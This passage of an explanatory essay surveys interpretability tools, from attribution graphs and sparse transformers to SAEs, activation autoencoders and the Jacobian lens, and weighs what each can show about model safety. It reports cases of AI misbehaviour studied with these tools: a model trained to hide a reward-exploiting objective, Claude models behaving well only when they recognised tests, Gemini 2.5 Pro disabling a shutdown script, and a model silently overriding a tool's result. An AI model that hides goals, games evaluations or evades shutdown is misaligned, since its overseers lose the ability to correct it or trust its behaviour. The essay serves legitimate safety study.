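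When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model stopped giving capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still said Dallas, so it was using the intermediate step.

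This is much more than researchers learned from the Kobe Bryant prompt, where they couldn't see how the features were connected. The same arrangement also worked with a different state, which hints at a general rule. The rule may have limits, since the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly in some swaps involving places other than US states.

Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit", and suppressing those features changed the line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to find no planning. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the transcoder had missed the plan.

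### What the traces miss

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts that gave a satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Human effort for one prompt of tens of words | A few hours |
| Next tokens on which the replacement model matched the original | 50% (18-layer model) |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

The first figure is a rough estimate by Lindsey and colleagues, who add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The second comes from Anthropic's 2025 research summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, so at three hours per graph, fully tracing a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Nobody would need to trace every token, but current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before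 they answer.

The 50% match comes from a demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without the corrections for each prompt, so a mistake in one layer could cause errors in all the later ones. They also left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. But the test used the small model, and the reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was nearly twice as large.

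In an attribution graph, error nodes represent the unexplained part of the computation. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, about 61% of the influence on the answer traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes. Sometimes almost nothing can be traced. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this one are often important for safety.

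The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default. When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this only by comparing prompts about Jordan with ones about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they activated the features for known answers, the model's answer was that Batkin played chess.

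Interventions give the graphs moderate support. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original model and in the graph's version of it pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Some of the agreement is guaranteed because the researchers hold part of the model fixed when they intervene. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

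Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter and easier to read, but they can hide steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model. On a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and then gave Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that path into features at the first layer.

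### Tracing attention

Holding attention fixed caused some of the worst failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that it does so because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word instead of another.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head's queries and keys both depend on the features active at their positions, so the researchers break the head's score into contributions from pairs of features:

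score = sum of qᵢ kⱼ Mᵢⱼ over all i and j, plus bias and error terms

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query's position, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key's position, and Mᵢⱼ is how well the head matches the two. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of attention layers, so they use SAE features at every layer to break long routes into single steps. But the contributions passing through MLP layers are then no longer simple sums, and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

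In the Aunt Sally example, some heads first mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of the important heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that it does this in the expected way, by recalling the colour of a banana and comparing it with the one in the question. Some attention heads respond when the colour and the fruit fit together, and others respond when they don't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the heads' queries flipped the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they may serve a fairly general purpose.

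The extended method still leaves gaps. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attend to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. They couldn't determine how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs. Positions in the text also compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation has to include why the head didn't attend to the other positions. Researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

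### Why many traces don't add up to a program

A program would specify what happens on any input, so researchers need to know which parts of a trace carry over to other prompts. Often the features don't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" covers only some of the contexts, and these features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Twelve traces of one simple behaviour may therefore have no obvious part in common.

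Researchers can instead read the connections between features directly. Part of the influence between two features depends on the prompt, through attention, but part is a fixed weight that researchers can calculate from the transcoder. In principle, these weights are the program, but many of them are interference weights.

The three colours stored as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane are enough to show how interference weights arise. Suppose a network's only job is to pass on how much red, green and blue is present. The ideal connections would be 1 from each colour to itself and 0 to the others. Because the arrows overlap, the connections it actually has are

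| | To red | To green | To blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From red | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| From green | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| From blue | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Anyone who read this table as a set of rules would conclude that red suppresses green. The connection is real, but it has no purpose and exists only because three colours have to fit into two dimensions.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained larger networks of this kind, such as one with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained the same network twice from different random starting points, the useful connections appeared both times, while the accidental ones differed. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small connections would not cleanly remove the accidental ones.

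Removing each connection to see whether the predictions get worse is more reliable, and it is feasible for a toy model. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, which form about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs. If the features are spread over many layers, each can directly affect only those in later layers, which rules out slightly more than half of the pairs. Testing the remaining 500 trillion or so at a million per second would take about 16 years, and each test requires running the model on a large amount of text. Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

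A cheaper method is TWERA, the measure that helped to distinguish the two green features. It adjusts the fixed weight V as follows:

TWERA = V × (average of aₛ aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the earlier and the later feature. If the two are never active together, the result is zero, which removes some real connections as well as accidental ones. For example, if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so TWERA would miss a rule such as "never do this when that is present".

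Removing interference would not be enough either. In the one-layer model described in Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers estimated that about half of the 331 million connections help the model's predictions at least slightly. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take only about 8 million connections, or 2.4% of the 331 million. That is fewer than the 50 million left after the researchers' own pruning, but still nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. Keeping 99% of the benefit would take about 45 million.

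Researchers have had more success when they restrict the subject. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100 and studied only the features that were active on them. The 18-layer model had 2,931 such features, which left fewer than 9 million pairs of features to consider instead of hundreds of trillions. Most of the connections between them then made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. The result describes a small piece of the program rather than a trace of a single run. The researchers could do this because they could list every problem in the subject, which they can't do for deception or medical advice.

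Olah and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may be able to ignore interference weights, since training doesn't favour them, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference is one proposed cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers could leave interference out when studying what a model has learned to do, but they might need to include it to predict how the model will respond to a hostile input.

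### Training networks to have readable circuits

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

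The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

A circuit for closing lists is more interesting because Gao and colleagues used it to predict the model's mistakes. Python lists are written in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket when it needs two. They also predicted that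 an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it write two when it needs one. Both predictions were right, and the first weakness also appeared in dense models of similar ability. Understanding a program makes such predictions possible in a way that a trace of one run does not, though this circuit handles only one very simple behaviour.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models reduce this tradeoff, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each.

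Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a leading model this way. They hope to find patterns in sparse models that dense ones share, and they have begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type.

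*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on short stories and then showed that the pruning step can create circuits that were not in the model. Drori made up a nonsense rule that no model would have learned from stories, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

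Another of Drori's tasks used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the first person's gender. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Many pruned circuits almost always got these sentences wrong, so they were using a rule that the full model didn't use.

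Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. Drori also switched off unused parts by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because predictions based on it held in the full model. A small circuit could perform well on the sentences used to find it and still not reflect how the full model works.

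### Handing the work to AI

If each circuit takes a person hours or days to trace, the obvious remedy is to have AI do the tracing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a system that automatically explains single weights. The system sets one weight to zero and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. It then shows those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One weight mattered mostly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

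The system then tests each guess by removing the weight everywhere except where the function says that it matters:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss when the weight is removed everywhere)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it in the predicted places leaves a rise of 2, the recovery is 0.8. The system also restores the weight only in the other places, which should recover very little. A guess passes if recovery is at least 0.75 in the predicted places and at most 0.25 in the others, and if the function picks out no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out guesses like "always". The researchers repeated the test on ten new sets of text and counted only weights that passed reliably.

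| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The sparse models did far better, which supports the claim that sparse training makes networks more readable. The share of weights with a reliable short description rose to about a quarter among those with the largest effects. But most weights in the sparse models had no such description, and almost none in the dense models did. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so they are closer to labels than to explanations of a weight's role.

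The AI agents that described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were also working on single parts. Combining the parts into an explanation of a behaviour requires different judgements, such as which features to group and which connections to ignore. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from AI-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable, though newer models may have changed that. The same researchers had also mislabelled many addition features from example texts, which they discovered when they could check the features against every possible sum. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is limited more by a lack of good units to work with than by a lack of effort, in which case faster AI would mostly produce longer descriptions of the wrong parts.

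### Whether a short description exists

All this work assumes that a model can be explained by something much simpler than its weights. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott dispute this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. They argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a far simpler and more efficient model in the first place.

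Sparse models are evidence against that last step. Their circuits are simpler than those of dense models, yet they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run, so a simple description doesn't imply an efficient model. Dense models may be efficient partly because they use the same weights for many purposes, which would also explain why they are hard to read.

A paragraph is also an unreasonably strict limit. Nobody can explain an operating system in a paragraph, but engineers can look up the part they need. Hendrycks and Hiscott's more serious objection is that any compression loses rare cases, where a model's behaviour is often most dangerous. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding the parts of the model responsible for one task, but when the task's format changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's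 performance. The bracket circuit is a counterexample, since understanding it led researchers to rare failures they might otherwise have missed. But it came from a tiny model that OpenAI trained to be readable.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, is more optimistic. His reply to the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) is that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a good reason to keep trying, but people designed only the architecture and the training, not the rules that training produced. Potts accepts that current approaches might fail and treats the scepticism as a reason to look for better ones.

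Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao likens full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. To show progress, Gao compares the sparse models with GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names such as "John" and "Mary", which researchers described in 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favors the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the 2022 team was explaining an existing model.

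Gao also admits that full understanding might be impossible and that every current method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests of an explanation. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Success would show that a short enough description exists for at least one model that learned ordinary language. It would not show whether the description stays manageable as models grow. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

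One commenter on Gao's post doubted that looking up only the relevant part, as engineers do, could give certainty about a behaviour, because a person would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for every small region of the data but none that covers them all. In that case, attribution graphs would still work for individual prompts, but they could not be combined into a program.

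## What can be done without understanding the computation

An auditor might find a dangerous aim inside a model without knowing how the model would pursue it, just as a customs officer can find a smuggled pistol without knowing how it fires. If so, safety researchers could do much of their work with a good dictionary of the model's concepts, before they learn the rules by which the model uses them. The comparisons with software, brains and languages leave out this possibility because they all treat understanding the program as the goal.

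### The argument from a complete list

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that developers can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules) only by trial and error. Looking inside models, Amodei hopes, might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. The same hope applied to a model's aims gives a simple argument:

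1. The dictionary lists every feature the model has.
2. Every label correctly states what its feature stands for.
3. A model can pursue an aim only if one of its features stands for that aim.
4. No feature in the dictionary stands for a dangerous aim.

The four premises logically imply that the model has no dangerous aim. None of them is about weights or circuits, so if all four were true, a dictionary would be enough.

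Existing dictionaries are far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet's, for example, lacked features for some London boroughs. Such gaps hardly matter when looking for interesting features, but they matter a great deal when trying to show that a feature doesn't exist. The missing features may also be the most important ones to find. SAEs learn what is common in their training text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that they miss concepts that appear rarely or that a model has pieced together from many documents.

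The labels would have to be extremely reliable. If 99.9% of the labels in a dictionary of 34 million features were right, 34,000 would still be wrong, and one of those could be the feature that mattered. People can't find these mistakes by checking every feature themselves, because there are too many to interpret by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out.

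The fourth premise would be a problem even if every label were perfect. A capable model needs features that represent deception, blackmail and theft in order to summarise a crime novel, recognise a fraudulent email or refuse to write one. Every useful model would therefore fail a check for dangerous concepts. The auditor would also have to know each feature's role, and its label may not help much with that, as the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview showed.

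The third premise may be false. A model that flatters people by agreeing with whatever they believe needs a feature for the user's opinion and another for agreement, but an honest model needs both too. The flattery comes from the connection between them, so a complete and correctly labelled list of the model's features might contain nothing suspicious.

A dictionary can still reveal a dangerous aim that has its own feature. Failing to find such a feature doesn't prove that a model is safe, but researchers have had some success using dictionaries to find out what is wrong with a model.

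### What dictionaries have found

The best-known test is an auditing game in which researchers tried to discover the hidden objective of a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. In the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its odd habits all came from the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

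SAEs helped uncover this objective, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts this as a success for SAEs. But a later study, in which AI agents did the auditing, made the result look less general. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The successful SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

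Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with an SAE trained only on ordinary text. They found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the model's hidden aim of exploiting a reward model. This is close to a direct test of the argument from a complete list. An auditor who searched the list for a hidden aim would have found only some of the biases it produced.

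Google DeepMind's team tested SAEs on practical tasks and was disappointed, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team expected probes (classifiers trained on activations) that used only a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary probes, because the features were supposed to be real concepts rather than accidents of the training examples. The SAE probes mostly did no better. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model).

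The clearest example from Lindsey's team at Anthropic concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's usual safety tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two prompts, only one of which suggested a test, and used the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When the team subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

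The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. The Google DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check. The team was most struck that a direction from a single pair of prompts worked better than anything from an SAE, after years of effort to extract cleaner concepts. Using the direction also didn't require knowing how the model recognises a test.

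The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it. Researchers are still developing SAEs. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described a new variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

### Tools that translate activations

Three newer tools turn an activation vector into words more directly than a feature dictionary does.

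| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An activation vector and a question about it | An answer in ordinary language |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation vector | A few short passages describing it |
| Jacobian lens | An activation vector | A ranked list of words |

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *LatentQA* describes how to make the training data. Researchers give a model an instruction, such as to invent a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and record its activations as the conversation continues. Because they know the instruction, they can write questions about those activations and supply the correct answers. The oracle learns to give these answers from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name, found that oracles improve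 if they first practise reconstructing the text that an activation came from.

The main weakness of this approach is that researchers can train an oracle only on questions they already know how to answer. They don't yet know how to answer the questions they care about most, such as why a model deceived someone, so they have to hope the training carries over.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on the *LatentQA* data and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. Asked about a model's reply to a request for help in bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The narrow set of training questions probably made both problems worse. But a question always gives an oracle something to build a plausible story around. If researchers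 ask whether a model has inferred that a user is Russian, a "yes" may come partly from the question.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets no question. It works like an SAE that has a piece of writing in the middle instead of a list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to make the following error small:

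‖h − ĥ‖²

If the vector contains a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" and the description leaves it out, the reconstructor is unlikely to restore it. So training rewards the verbaliser for mentioning whatever matters most for rebuilding the vector.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was enough to account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. The researchers then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

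They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

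The most useful application so far is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive actions, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

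Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested these measurements indirectly. When they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, the model's measured suspicion that it was being tested fell or stayed the same. It rose when they pushed the activations towards the direction for being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

The percentages themselves mean less than they seem to. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each reply and counted the whole reply if any one of them mentioned a test. If the grader wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, this rule would flag

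1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of replies by mistake. The rule can also miss a suspicion that appears only briefly. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it outright. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare one test with another, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

In the auditing game, AI auditors with an NLA discovered the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts without seeing any of the model's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA improved their results, but they still missed the objective at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often described particular biases but not the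 idea that connected them.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford study. Some of its output may have come from what it had learned rather than from the vector. This may not matter to an auditor, because either source exposes the objective, but it makes the result weaker evidence that an NLA describes only what an activation contains.

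NLAs also invent details. In the rabbit example, the description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such line. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was thinking.

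The amount of output is another limit. At about 500 tokens per vector, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and AI agents routinely produce transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers can use it, without a second language model, to find which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, at that point or later.

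Suppose that researchers change an activation very slightly at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final activations, from which the model calculates its scores for each word. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each final number changes for each small change at the earlier layer. Its values depend on the text, so the researchers average it over many positions in a thousand texts. Call the result J. For an activation vector h, the lens then calculates

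word scores = U × norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the vector, and U is the grid of weights the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The lens outputs the highest-scoring words.

Averaging over many texts makes the scores general. In a text with a question about capitals, strengthening a representation of France might make the model output "Paris". Across a thousand texts, its most consistent effect should be to make mentions of France more likely.

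Each word has its own direction in the activations, so the lens is effectively a dictionary whose labels come from the model's vocabulary. Each label describes what its direction tends to cause, rather than what activates it, as in most SAE dictionaries. This is closer to describing the direction's role, but only its average role and only in terms of words.

The researchers call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe the J-space. Formally, it contains every vector of the form

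a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction for one word, none of the strengths a is negative, and at most k of them are above zero. The researchers choose k, and they acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, it only counted. But in the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code or had recognised search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In the model with the planted objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

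The researchers also suppressed the J-space to see what the model needed it for. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning it had to do without writing anything down. They concluded that the J-space works somewhat like a shared workspace, where one part of the model can store an intermediate result for many others to use. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so reading it shows only a small part of the model's computation.

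The lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. An improved version, the J++ lens, came out in October. Anthropic explains that some positions in the text had added a lot of noise to the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor results. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

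Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review, and the researcher, writing on LessWrong, was largely convinced. The strongest evidence came from questions with a hidden step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. In the middle layers, swapping France for another country changed the answer more effectively than swapping Paris for another city. If the model had only a vague sense of Frenchness, the two swaps should have been about equally effective. The reviewer's own team reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 texts.

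The reviewer was more cautious about the safety results. Anthropic had found that removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space could bring out bad behaviour in tests. But the removal may also have stopped the model from writing those words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The reviewer recommended the lens for suggesting hypotheses about a model but doubted that it could confirm them.

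### Content without computation

The reviewer also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, a distinction that applies to all three tools. The Jacobian lens finds variables, so it shows that a model has represented France but not how the model got there from "champagne".

The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers using NLAs can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts they are trying to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree. They write that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithms a model uses, and that a verbaliser might infer more than the activation contains.

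One of their cases shows both the limitation and a way to work despite it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had already worked out. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had probably noticed the mismatch, not planned to deceive anyone.

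To test this account, the researchers made an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool. The researchers got the idea from the NLA with little effort, and a partial trace confirmed it. Without the trace, they would have had only a plausible explanation from a method known to produce false claims.

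Reading the content of a model's variables may also reveal a little about its computation. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer's team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean?" appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, often shortly before words such as "poem" or "song". Pushing the activations away from these tokens seemed to make the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. If this preliminary result holds up, some of a model's variables describe what it is about to compute.

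### What different safety questions need

How much these limitations matter depends on what researchers want to know. Sometimes they only want to know what a model is representing now, for example whether it represents its situation as a test or a web page as an attempt to manipulate it. For this they need a tool with a known error rate, but they don't need to know how the model computed the representation, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without knowing what caused the fever.

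Error rates are still scarce, however. One reader of the LessWrong review measured how well a Jacobian lens for a Qwen model could detect that the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and raised no false alarms on the control examples. But a simple classifier that counted words in the transcript, without using the model's internals, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the lens didn't clearly outperform the classifier.

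Knowing a model's representations is not enough to explain why it did something, because several explanations may fit them. Researchers also need to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes, or find independent evidence for that cause. They seldom need to understand the whole program. For example, Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team started with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the researchers reached this result without looking at its activations.

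In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the written text wasn't enough to explain why. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. Because the data existed, the explanation is convincing even to someone who doubts NLAs. It doesn't identify the circuits that made the model guess at a user's native language, but fixing the data didn't require knowing them.

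Predicting what a model will do in conditions nobody has tested is much harder. Researchers can't translate an activation that hasn't occurred yet. They can approximate some untested conditions, as Anthropic did by making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to think it was being tested, but they have to think of the condition first. A model may also be unable to describe what would change its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to behave differently when it sees a secret trigger.

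Rules are much more useful than translations for such predictions. The circuit for closing Python lists let researchers predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen. They needed a rule for only one behaviour, so even a partial understanding of the program can help here. But one rule can't establish that a model will never do a certain thing.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by monitoring a model while it works. They can check what it is representing when a new situation arises, instead of having to predict what it will do. This works only if the monitor is accurate in situations it wasn't tested on, uses little enough compute to run all the time, and is fast enough to stop the model before it does harm. Probes and SAEs meet the compute requirement, but NLAs don't.

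### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

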